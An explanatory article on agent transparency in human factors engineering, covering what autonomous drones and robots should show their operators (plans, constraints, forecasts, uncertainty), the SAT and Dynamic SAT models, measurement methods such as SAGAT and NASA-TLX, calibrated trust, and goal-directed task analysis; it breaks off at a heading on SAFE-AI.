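# What autonomous agents should show their human operators: plans, decisions, costs, rewards and constraints

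## What does a human operator need to know about an autonomous agent?

Agent transparency, a topic in human factors engineering (the discipline that fits machines to the people who use them), concerns what an autonomous system should show its supervisor: what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Much of the research is military. About half of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) involved military tasks such as directing uncrewed aircraft. The rest came from driving, civil aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics.

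Suppose one person directs several drones and needs a close look at a suspected roadside bomb. Planning software proposes a drone that is eleven minutes away, although another is only four minutes away. The proposal looks like a mistake because the map doesn't show that the job needs a thermal camera, which the nearer drone lacks. This example is invented, but one of the displays that Kilgore and Voshell (2014) designed for supervising mixed teams of vehicles, in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, addresses the same problem. A vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, use the design to show how an operator could quickly see why the agent passed over the closest vehicle.

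The planning software in this example is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from people. The person is the operator, who directs, supervises or approves the agent's work while it runs. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent intends to take, such as flying to the road, circling twice, sending pictures and returning. Some agents instead follow a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state, such as going home if the battery is below 30 per cent and otherwise continuing to circle. An interface can draw a plan as a line on a map, but a policy is harder to draw because the path depends on what happens along the way.

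An agent usually chooses between plans by comparing numbers. A cost is a number it tries to keep low, and a reward is a number it tries to make high. Suppose the cost of a flight is its minutes plus twice its litres of fuel. The near drone needs 4 minutes and 1 litre, so its cost is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The distant drone needs 11 minutes and 3 litres, so its cost is 17. The agent still rejects the near drone because it has no thermal camera, and the camera is a constraint. A constraint is a condition a plan must satisfy whatever its cost, such as staying out of a no-fly zone or keeping a battery reserve. If the designers had instead treated a missing camera as a penalty of 8 points, the near drone would cost 14 and the agent would send it.

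An operator who can see the constraint can also catch a mistake in it. For example, a technician might have fitted a thermal camera to the near drone this morning without anyone updating the software's records. The agent's proposal would then be wrong even though its calculations were correct. The operator may well know about the new camera, but will only think to mention it if the display shows that the choice of drone depended on the camera.

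### Why reliable agents are hard to supervise

Supervision gets harder as agents improve, according to Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used theory of how operators keep track of a situation. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when they must. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's release on the paper, attributes this to complacency when nothing goes wrong, too much trust in the automation, and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

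An operator who reviews 40 proposals a shift from an agent that errs once in 20 sees an average of two errors a shift and stays in practice at finding them. If the agent errs once in 2,000 proposals, the operator sees an average of one error every 50 shifts, and that error looks much like the nearly 2,000 good proposals the operator approved in a row before it.

Endsley's remedies include using autonomy only where necessary, keeping systems simple and consistent, and making mode changes obvious, as well as showing more information. But using less autonomy gives up some of its benefits, which is why transparency has attracted so much interest. Van de Merwe and colleagues call transparency a potential "free lunch" because operators who can see an agent's workings may stay aware of the situation without the agent doing any less work.

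In some settings, no display would be enough. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) discusses AI operations that run too fast, or involve too much data, for people to manage by hand. Operators there aren't expected to step in before an error occurs. They can still switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on, and for that they need information about trends and limits more than about each single action.

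### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Engineers use "transparent" in two conflicting senses. In the first, a person sees *through* the system. Van de Merwe and colleagues give the example of a remotely operated robot with very little delay, good feedback and an immersive display. The operator seems to handle distant objects directly and stops noticing the machinery. In the second, a person sees *into* the system because the designer has deliberately made its workings visible. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of transparency*, find the same conflict in debates about artificial intelligence.

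The choice between them can lead to deaths. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, read the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, as a failure of seeing-through design. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, so pilots could more easily pitch the nose up too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down, without notifying the pilots, whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The crew manual did not mention MCAS, and pilots moving from older models received no training on it. In both accidents a faulty sensor falsely indicated a steep climb, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots fought a system whose existence and purpose were not shown in the cockpit.

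Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing operators every automatic function would almost certainly overload them, and some functions work well unseen. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids without telling the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. Whether operators need to know about a function seems to depend on whether they may ever have to intervene. Boeing wrongly assumed that a human would never need to correct MCAS.

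An operator who approves or overrides an agent's plans has to intervene routinely, so the seeing-into sense of transparency is the relevant one, and the one human factors researchers normally intend. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call it "apparency", but the term has not caught on. Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Under this definition, transparency depends on the display, and publishing an agent's source code would do very little to help the person directing the drones.

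What an operator needs also depends on how much time they have. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which provides a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which provides the reasoning behind an action or recommendation after the fact. In the committee's view, an operator under time pressure will decide mostly from the live display, and explanations will mainly help them understand the system better for next time. When there is time to read explanations, both can affect the current decision.

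### Situation awareness

A transparent display is meant to give the operator situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

In the drone example, an operator at the first level sees that the distant drone has 45 per cent of its battery left and faces a strong headwind. Comprehension means understanding that in this wind the drone can reach the road and return with almost no battery to spare. Projection means foreseeing that if the search takes more than five minutes, the drone will have to leave before it finishes. An operator can read the battery figure correctly and still miss the five-minute limit, which is what matters for the decision. Chen and colleagues introduced the SAT model in the 2014 report, adapting these levels to sort what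 an agent should show.

Uncertainty enters at every level. The National Academies use a scheme from Endsley and Jones in which the data may be missing, old or contradictory, the system may have misclassified them, and its forecast may be wrong even if the classification is right. It is also uncertain whether the chosen action will bring the result people want. If a display shows only one confidence figure, such as 80 per cent, the operator cannot tell whether the problem is a blurred camera or an unpredictable wind, which call for different responses.

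Evidence suggests that operators with better situation awareness tend to perform better. According to the National Academies, Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. An association of that size leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. Skilled operators may simply do well on both measures, and a well-informed operator can still make bad decisions.

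### Measuring what operators know

The best-tested method is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks questions about it. For the drones, the experimenter might ask which vehicle has the least battery, whether it can complete its task, and which vehicle will reach the road first. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, or with the answers of experts who had full knowledge of it. Because the questions cover each level separately, the results can show that a new display improved perception but left projection unchanged. Writing good questions requires first analyzing the operator's job in detail.

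*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as current best practice. It reports Endsley's finding that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. Endsley invented SAGAT, so independent confirmation would be useful. Evidence on the method's reliability is limited and mixed, and reviewers disagree about whether freezing the task disturbs the awareness being measured. Freezing does make SAGAT awkward to use outside a simulator.

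Asking operators how aware they felt would be easier, but their answers seldom agree with SAGAT scores. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload, and people also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task has gone well. This is a serious weakness when judging a transparent display, which could make operators feel well informed while they remain wrong about the battery.

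### Measuring how hard they work

Transparency could raise or lower an operator's workload, which is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out arguments for both effects. More information gives the operator more to process, but an operator who can see the agent's state directly no longer has to work it out. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, and suggest offsetting this by having the agent calculate some things for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success.

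The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Operators fill it in during a task or straight after it. They rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure they also compare the six in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and pick from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks an item becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

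score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Here each r is a rating from 0 to 100 and each w is a weight from 0 to 5. For example, a drone operator might rate mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, performance 40, frustration 40 and physical demand 10 (a high performance rating means a poor result). With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, the score is 980 / 15, or about 65. The plain average is 50, because the irrelevant physical rating lowers it.

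Many studies now skip the comparisons and report this plain average, known as raw TLX, a practice that *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) examines. According to NASA's manual, an earlier version of the scale used the weights to reduce differences between raters, since people do not all mean the same thing by workload. Studies that compute the score differently are therefore hard to compare. The questionnaire is widely used, and Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it. But it records how hard the work felt, so an operator who has stopped checking the agent may report a very low workload.

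### Calibrated trust

The operator must accept the agent's proposal or override it. Chen and colleagues classify the possible outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise.

| The agent's proposal | What the operator does | Use of the agent | Trust | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
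| Right | Overrides it or wrongly changes it | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper rejection | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another wrong choice | Error | Error | Error |

Chen and colleagues call proper rejection "proper disuse". They also use "false alarm" in an unusual sense, to mean that the operator has treated a bad proposal as a good one, whether or not an alarm sounded. Sending the near drone because the distant one looks like a mistake is disuse, while approving the distant drone when the near one got its camera this morning is misuse. The last row shows that an operator who rejects a bad plan still needs enough information to choose a better one.

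An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the case at hand. A single accuracy figure can hide poor calibration. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and 90 are right. An operator who approves everything makes the right call 90 times, accepting every good proposal but rejecting none of the bad ones. A second operator wrongly overrides 5 good proposals but catches and corrects 8 of the 10 bad ones, making 93 right calls. The second operator's total is only slightly higher, but it includes stopping most of the agent's errors. If a bad proposal can destroy a vehicle or kill someone, stopping those errors matters more than the small difference in the total.

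Disuse of automation can also be fatal. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation accidents, describes the 2015 crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed all eleven people on board. The crew became disoriented in fog at night soon after take-off. They had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. The slides attribute the delay to distrust. That is plausible, but the crew may also have been too disoriented to realize how badly they needed the hover, in which case they lacked situation awareness.

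Operators need to know an agent's purpose, process and performance to calibrate their trust in it, according to Chen and colleagues, who draw these three categories from earlier work by Lee and See. For example, the operator of an uncrewed ground vehicle needs to know that its current job is to look for threats along a route, whether its software identifies threats or only monitors the area, and that it tends to be unreliable on a certain kind of terrain. Knowing about this unreliability should make the operator more wary whenever the vehicle enters such terrain.

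Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", although designers often hope it will. A good display should bring an operator's trust into line with the agent's reliability, so that trust is low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a fairly reliable one and high only for one that hardly ever fails. An experiment in which operators report more trust after seeing explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations worked. The increase may even be a bad sign. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations encouraged over-reliance, including some where the explanation gave people no meaningful new information.

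## How does the situation awareness-based transparency model sort this information?

Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what the interface shows about the agent into levels. Each level supports one of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which describe what an operator knows.

| SAT level | What the display shows | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
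| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Photograph the suspected bomb; send the distant drone; its battery is at 45 per cent |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints and affordances it considered | The job needs a thermal camera, and the nearer drone has none on record |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions | It arrives in eleven minutes and can search for about five, less if the headwind strengthens |

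An affordance, the opposite of a constraint, is a feature of the situation that makes an action possible or easier, such as a clear line of sight to the road. The second level can also include resource limits, risks, trade-offs between alternatives and the agent's past performance.

### Where the levels come from

Endsley's theory supplied the three-part structure. The other two main sources are about the agent and about trust in it.

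The belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995, describes a rational agent in terms of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has committed to doing. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a cycle in which the agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, selects a goal, and then carries out a plan. In the drone example, the agent believes that the near drone has no thermal camera, wants pictures of the road, and intends to send the distant drone. Separating the three helps an operator who suspects a mistake, because a false belief needs a different correction from a wrong goal. Desires and intentions fit easily into SAT's first level, but the agent's beliefs about its surroundings may appear as basic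 information at level 1 or as reasons at level 2.

The third source is the trio of purpose, process and performance from research on trust. Lee proposed in 2012 that a display should show all three, along with their history, simplified so as not to overwhelm the operator. Chen and colleagues put most of this in level 1, as the agent's current goal, its planning and progress, and its current performance. This changed the meaning of "purpose" somewhat. In Bhaskara's summary of the trust research, purpose includes why designers developed the automation, while a SAT display shows the agent's current goal. A new operator could know that goal for a drone without knowing that its makers never intended it for use over a crowd.

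### Why a hurried operator can skip a level

In Endsley's model, comprehension builds on what a person has perceived, and projection builds on both. Chen and colleagues say that transparency levels need not build on each other in this way, because their levels cover different aspects of the agent and an operator may not need all of them. When time is short, the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3) may be enough. An operator with ten seconds to decide might see only "send drone 4, arrives in eleven minutes, likely to succeed" and approve it.

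That seems right for routine decisions, but without level 2, nothing on the screen mentions the thermal camera, so the operator has no cue to correct the outdated equipment record. Skipping the reasoning is safest when someone has already checked the agent's assumptions or when the operator can easily reverse a bad decision.

In the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, each more transparent display generally kept everything from the previous one and added to it. Operators might see level 1, then levels 1 and 2, then all three. No group saw levels 1 and 3 alone, so the claim that some operators can do without level 2 rests on argument rather than on these experiments.

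### What each level looks like on a screen

A map with a route drawn on it conveys much of the level 1 information. FLEX-IT, a prototype interface for controlling uncrewed vehicles, shows possible paths as dashed lines, which become solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can therefore tell proposed paths from confirmed ones at a glance. Chen and colleagues also suggest showing quantities against their limits, such as remaining fuel as a share of the tank's capacity.

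Level 2 is harder to draw. A no-fly zone can go on the map, but a missing camera has no location to mark. With Kilgore and Voshell's icons, which use size for arrival time and opacity for fitness to the task, the near drone would appear large but faint and the distant one small but solid. However, the 2014 report is inconsistent about what size means. For IMPACT, a US military project in which one person supervises several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, Chen and colleagues suggest making an icon larger the better the vehicle suits the plan, so an operator who moved between the two displays could misread a large icon.

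Kilgore and Voshell's fuel display, which the report also uses, shows a constraint and how close a plan comes to breaking it. A grid of blocks represents the full tank. Each plan's fuel appears as a set of blocks in its own colour, in the order the vehicle will burn them. Grey blocks are the reserve, and a bright red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. Suppose the tank has 20 blocks and the line sits at 4. Plans the operator has approved will use 11 blocks, which leaves 9. A proposed detour needs 7 more, which leaves 2, so two of the detour's blocks fall below the line and the display highlights them. The operator can see that the detour uses too much fuel and that shortening it by two blocks would keep it within the limit.

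Another design deals with a lost radio link. A red X, labeled with the time, marks where the vehicle lost contact, and a dashed line with a second X shows where it had been heading. A new dashed line with an arrow shows where its programming now sends it, and a solid circle marks where it will go once the link returns. The operator cannot redirect the vehicle while the link is down, but can still work out where to look for it.

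At level 3, a timeline gives each vehicle its own row, with longer bars for longer tasks. Wide margins around a projected path show that the vehicle may not follow it exactly. A colour-coded list can show how reliable each input to the plan is, with green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for deteriorated. A weather report might turn yellow as it gets older. In the thermal camera example, a yellow mark beside "equipment records, last checked nine days ago" could have prompted the operator to mention this morning's repair.

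Chen and colleagues concede that research gives no clear answer on how best to display uncertainty. They recommend ranges or confidence limits over bare probabilities, graphics for comparing uncertainties, and special training for operators. The same change can look trivial or dramatic depending on how it is expressed. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 seems slight, but the odds increase about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues also advise military designers to present the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people who see a choice in terms of losses tend to take bigger risks. However, a display of success rates makes it easy to overlook that the chance of failure in the same example falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

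Putting all the information into one symbol does not solve the problem either. De Visser and colleagues designed an icon that uses colours, panels and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues object that operators would have to memorize too many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly the same.

### The same information at different levels

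The levels can easily overlap. The fuel blocks forecast how much fuel will remain after a plan, which fits level 3, but they also explain the agent's choice, so the report places them under level 2. It lists the agent's history of past performance under both levels.

This overlap is a bigger problem for researchers than for designers, because researchers have displayed different information under the same level. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies of an agent that recommends plans for uncrewed vehicles. The first included uncertainty in level 3 with the other projections, while the second added it after level 3 as a separate condition. In a third study, of a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, the level 1 display included the strongest current influence on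 the robot's reasoning, although reasoning is supposed to be added at level 2.

Bhaskara found that the amount of information at each level varied between studies and that some studies did not use the SAT levels at all. To compare them, Bhaskara relabelled their displays as low, medium, high and very high transparency, but "high" still covered different things. In some studies it added predicted outcomes. In Wright and colleagues' convoy study it added the age of the report behind the agent's advice, such as "1 hour" for a report of dense fog, which is more detail about the reasoning, not a forecast. A finding that "level 3 helps" or "high transparency hurts" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was on the screen. The results have been mixed.

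### Dynamic SAT: the operator can answer back

In the 2014 model, information about the agent flows to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that this one-way flow is too limited for agents that can learn from people or at least understand their instructions. In their Dynamic SAT model, the human and the agent inform each other about their goals, reasoning and projections.

In their example, an agent bases a plan on three constraints, x, y and z. The operator knows from intelligence reports that the agent cannot access that z doesn't matter, and tells the agent to plan around x and y alone. If the agent had shown only its plan, the operator might never have realized that z was making the plan worse. In the drone example, z might be an instruction to avoid a market that the operator knows is closed today.

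The model is "dynamic" because a change in one part of the agent's decision-making affects the others. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. Once it chooses the tree, it reasons about the obstacles on that route and forecasts that it will reach the tree. An obstruction on the way changes the forecast. Forecasts can also change goals. When the vehicle later sets off for the sign and gets stuck in a mud puddle, the mismatch between its predicted and actual positions makes it replan, with the new goal of getting out of the mud.

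The human has a "privileged loop" into this process and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast at any time. The agent should also show how it understands the human's tasks and the tasks they share. The robotic mule's display already takes a first step towards this by showing what the robot perceives its human teammates to be doing. If the robot mistakes taking cover for a rest stop, a soldier can see from the display what needs correcting.

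They hope that two-way communication will also reduce information overload, since operators could ask for what they need. This was still a proposal. The experiments they reviewed had mostly tested information flowing from the agent to the human, and they left the effects of two-way transparency to future work. They also thought that letting operators type messages to the planning agent would require either extensive training or an agent that could reliably read ordinary language. Language models have since made such an agent much more practical.

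An operator who can drop constraints may mistakenly drop one that matters, which is a new risk. If z is the battery reserve, ignoring it could mean losing the drone. The links between the parts of the model suggest that, as a safeguard, the agent should recalculate the forecast and show it before the change takes effect. The operator can then reconsider on seeing, for example, that the drone would arrive four minutes sooner but have a 30 per cent chance of not getting home.

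### Two rival ways to sort the information

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research had published a different scheme a year before the SAT report. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, starts from the kinds of thing a person needs to understand about a robot, and calls each of them a model:

- **Intentional model:** why the robot exists and how it will generally behave towards people, including whether and when it might override an order.
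- **Task model:** its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors.
- **Analytical model:** the principles and data behind its decisions.
- **Environment model:** its understanding of terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers in one place for a long time. If the operator knows it is checking a victim for signs of life, the hovering makes sense. If it is supposed to be returning to base, something has probably gone wrong. The analytical model might show the operator that the robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who then learns that someone has compromised the sensors can take more manual control of the robot's navigation.

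Two further models cover what the robot understands about the human. The teamwork model shows who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model shows whether the robot has detected that the operator is stressed, fatigued or overloaded. If the robot is about to take over more of the work because it judges the operator to be overloaded, it should show the operator that judgement, which may be wrong.

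Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes the SAT model as having levels and Lyons's scheme as having dimensions, and points out that in both the agent sends the information and the human receives it. Lyons's scheme covers the division of labour and the operator's condition, which the original SAT levels leave out. It has no separate category for predicted outcomes, which matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to approve a plan. Lyons also notes that training before the mission can teach people much about a robot's purpose and how it analyzes data. That leaves more room on the screen for information that changes from minute to minute.

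*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) derives three requirements from how people and robots depend on each other when they work together. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment. Predictability means that each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means that each can influence the other's behaviour, whether by order, suggestion or warning.

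To find out what a particular team needs, designers break the job into tasks and list the capacities each one requires. They then use colours to rate how well each team member could perform the task or support whoever is performing it. Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee mug but cannot always recognize one. The robot is rated yellow because its reliability is limited, and a person who could help it recognize the mug is also rated yellow because they could improve that reliability. These ratings show that the two could usefully work together, so the robot might show the person which object it has selected and accept a correction. If the object weighs more than the robot can lift, the robot needs the person's help, and the rating is orange.

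This approach gives a reason for each item on the display, whereas SAT lists things that might belong there. Johnson and colleagues say the aim is to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability to support the necessary relationships, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The approach requires a detailed analysis for every new job. SAFE-AI, a framework from 2022, also starts from what the human needs to know. The 2014 SAT levels don't cover directability, so an operator may understand perfectly why a plan is bad and have no way to change it. Dynamic SAT later tried to fill this gap.

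### Is situation awareness a sound foundation?

Some researchers doubt situation awareness, the concept that gives SAT its name. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors research is prone to "folk models", everyday ideas that look like scientific explanations. They say that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The paper's main example is complacency, but critics have made the same complaint about situation awareness. If an operator misses a low battery, an investigator may blame a loss of situation awareness and then cite the missed battery as evidence of that loss, which is circular. Dekker and Hollnagel would pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to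 the characteristics of people's performance.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, three automation researchers, replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can distinguish all three from performance and measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also rejected the charge that claims about these concepts can't be proved false.

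SAGAT supports them on this last point, because its questions have right and wrong answers regardless of what happens later in the mission. A researcher's prediction that a new display will improve operators' answers can therefore be wrong. The circularity charge is stronger after an accident, when the investigator has to infer awareness from the outcome because nobody questioned the operator at the time.

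Endsley's 2015 reply to critics mostly addressed misreadings of the three-level model, including the idea that people must complete each level before moving to the next. Endsley answered that awareness also works from the top down, since an expectation about what will happen next can direct a person's attention to a particular gauge. Endsley's model and SAT therefore differ less than Chen and colleagues' account suggests, although Endsley's levels still describe a person's understanding, while SAT's describe information about an agent.

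Designers could still use SAT to organize a display if the concept of situation awareness were abandoned. Goals, reasons and forecasts are different kinds of information whether or not they correspond to three levels of awareness. But designers would need separate evidence that showing reasons produces comprehension, or that showing forecasts helps operators make their own. Counting how often operators accept good plans and reject bad ones avoids much of the dispute, and would satisfy Dekker and Hollnagel's preference for studying performance. Questions about each level are more useful for finding out why a display failed.

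In 2015, Dekker added a moral objection, that investigations and courts now accuse practitioners of "losing situation awareness" as though that explained the accident. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on Dekker's article, replies that this criticism assumes one particular approach to the concept, and that systems rather than people lose situation awareness. The drone with the new thermal camera fits this view well, because what the technician knew never reached the software's records. Blaming the seven wasted minutes on the operator's awareness would leave the faulty record uncorrected for the next mission.

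## How do designers work out what a particular operator needs?

Designers start from the decisions the operator has to make and work back to the information each decision requires. The SAT levels list things an agent could show, but the list is the same for every job, so designers can't tell from it whether a drone operator needs the age of the equipment records on the main screen. An operator deciding whether to accept the distant drone needs to know what equipment each drone carries and whether that record is up to date. A designer who listed only the planner's own variables could easily miss the second item, because the planner never uses it.

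Designers need to learn how operators combine data as well as which data they look at. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) cites research that traced 57 per cent of controllers' operational errors to problems involving the radar display. Misidentified information played a part in 14 per cent of errors and "inappropriate use of displayed data" in 47 per cent, with some errors in both groups. In most of these display-related errors, then, the controller had the data but misjudged what it meant or what would happen next.

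### Goal-directed task analysis

Endsley's method for finding this out is goal-directed task analysis. Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements*, describes it as a form of cognitive task analysis, the study of the thinking that a job demands. The analyst identifies the major goals of the job, divides them into subgoals, and lists the decisions that each subgoal involves, usually as questions. Under each question goes the information needed to answer it, at Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. One branch of Endsley and Rodgers's analysis, for controllers who direct aircraft between airports, runs like this:

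| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid conflicts |
| Subgoal | Separate aircraft, which includes assessing their current separation |
| Decision | Does the vertical separation meet or exceed the limit? |
| Level 1 information | Each aircraft's altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent |
| Level 2 information | The vertical distance between the aircraft now |
| Level 3 information | The vertical distance between them further along their routes |

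All three levels matter when, for example, one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and another is descending towards it from 33,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. They are 3,000 feet apart now, and will be at the same height in two minutes unless the second aircraft levels off. If its assigned altitude is 31,000 feet, the gap should stop shrinking at 1,000 feet. A display that showed only the present gap would be accurate but would not warn the controller that the gap was closing.

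Endsley and Rodgers built the analysis with eight experienced controllers who were teaching at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy. They began with an existing list of controllers' tasks. They then replayed one or two real incidents to prompt each controller's memory, interviewed the controller for an hour and a half, and drew up a draft for the controller to correct in a second session. Experts tend to summarize and over-generalize when describing their own work, so the researchers also checked the drafts against seven videotaped simulations of about half an hour each. Finally, all eight controllers reviewed the complete analysis.

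The analysis records what controllers would ideally like to know, even if no current system can supply it. It deliberately leaves out how they get each piece of information, whether from radar, a paper strip or a pilot on the radio. This makes it useful for designing a new system, since a list of today's instruments would mostly lead to a copy of today's control room. The analysis also excludes fixed knowledge, such as rules and procedures, which people can learn in training.

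It doesn't prioritise the goals, however, so designers still have to decide what to show. They can't show everything at once, but hiding whatever seems secondary is risky. Endsley and Rodgers argue that information only becomes less important for a while, never irrelevant, and that controllers need some awareness of it to notice when it matters again. They describe a near-collision between two airliners in which the controller knew of the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks and stopped monitoring it. One pilot's last-minute manoeuvre avoided the collision but injured 24 people. A small cue for each secondary item, with the details one click away, might be a reasonable compromise.

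Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) applied the same method to ship pilots in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*. They interviewed eight pilots about docking at a difficult wharf on the Saint Lawrence river, where ships must turn 90 degrees to enter the basin. The analysis produced 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 information requirements, of which 80 were at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The higher levels have fewer requirements because each judgement draws on several readings. For example, the pilot combines the wind, the current and the ship's handling to judge how far the ship will drift, and uses that to predict where it will be at the turn. Pilots coming downstream had two ways of docking, but their goals and information requirements were much the same, so one display might serve both.

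The list depends on what the interviews captured. Haffaci and colleagues could not watch the pilots at work during the pandemic, so they relied on what the pilots could remember and put into words with the help of a video of the manoeuvre. The list could therefore be missing habits that pilots no longer notice. All eight pilots were also highly experienced, and a novice might attend to different things. Some entries name a source of information instead of the information itself. For deciding where to begin the turn, for example, level 1 consists of looking around, the electronic chart and reports from the officer at the bow. A designer who wanted to replace the chart would still have to find out what the pilot reads from it.

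### When an agent takes over part of the job

The controllers and pilots in these studies did the work themselves. Once an agent does some of it, the person needs information about the agent too, and what they need depends on how the two divide the work.

Interdependence analysis, the colour-rating method from Coactive Design, addresses this directly. It covers skills, senses and physical abilities as well as information. Johnson and colleagues have the analyst repeat the ratings for each possible team arrangement, with a different member performing the task and the others supporting.

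For the suspected roadside bomb, the drone's software might identify the object while the operator checks the result. The operator then needs the picture and some sign of which features the software identified with low confidence. If the operator instead identifies the object from live video while the drone circles for a better angle, the operator mainly needs to know which angles the drone can reach and how long it can stay. Both arrangements have the same goal, so designers who analyze only the goal could miss the difference in what the operator needs.

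Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, where one party cannot do the task without the other, from soft ones, where help is optional but makes the team faster or more reliable. A drone may be able to fly to the road unaided, but a message that it is running late is still useful because the operator can warn the people waiting for its pictures. Designers can easily overlook soft dependencies if they look only for things the agent can't do, yet Johnson and colleagues think managing them well often separates great teams from good ones.

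Help can also create new needs. In one example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, an operator who hands route planning to an agent then needs to see and correct the route. Designers therefore have to repeat the analysis as the design changes, which takes a lot of work.

For missions that nobody has yet flown with autonomous drones, designers can work from scenarios. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) draws on work with firefighters and other emergency responders to develop questions for finding out what people and drones need from each other. In one scenario, a drone finds someone in a river and decides whether to request a flotation device from another drone by comparing the delivery time with the rescue boat's expected arrival. A human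 watching the video may see that the victim is already safe on a branch, or that overhanging trees would block the delivery.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain the decision, the reason for it and the key information the agent had when it decided. People can then correct specific errors in that information. For example, if the boat's crew see that the agent expects them in nine minutes, they can reply that they will be there in four.

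### SAFE-AI

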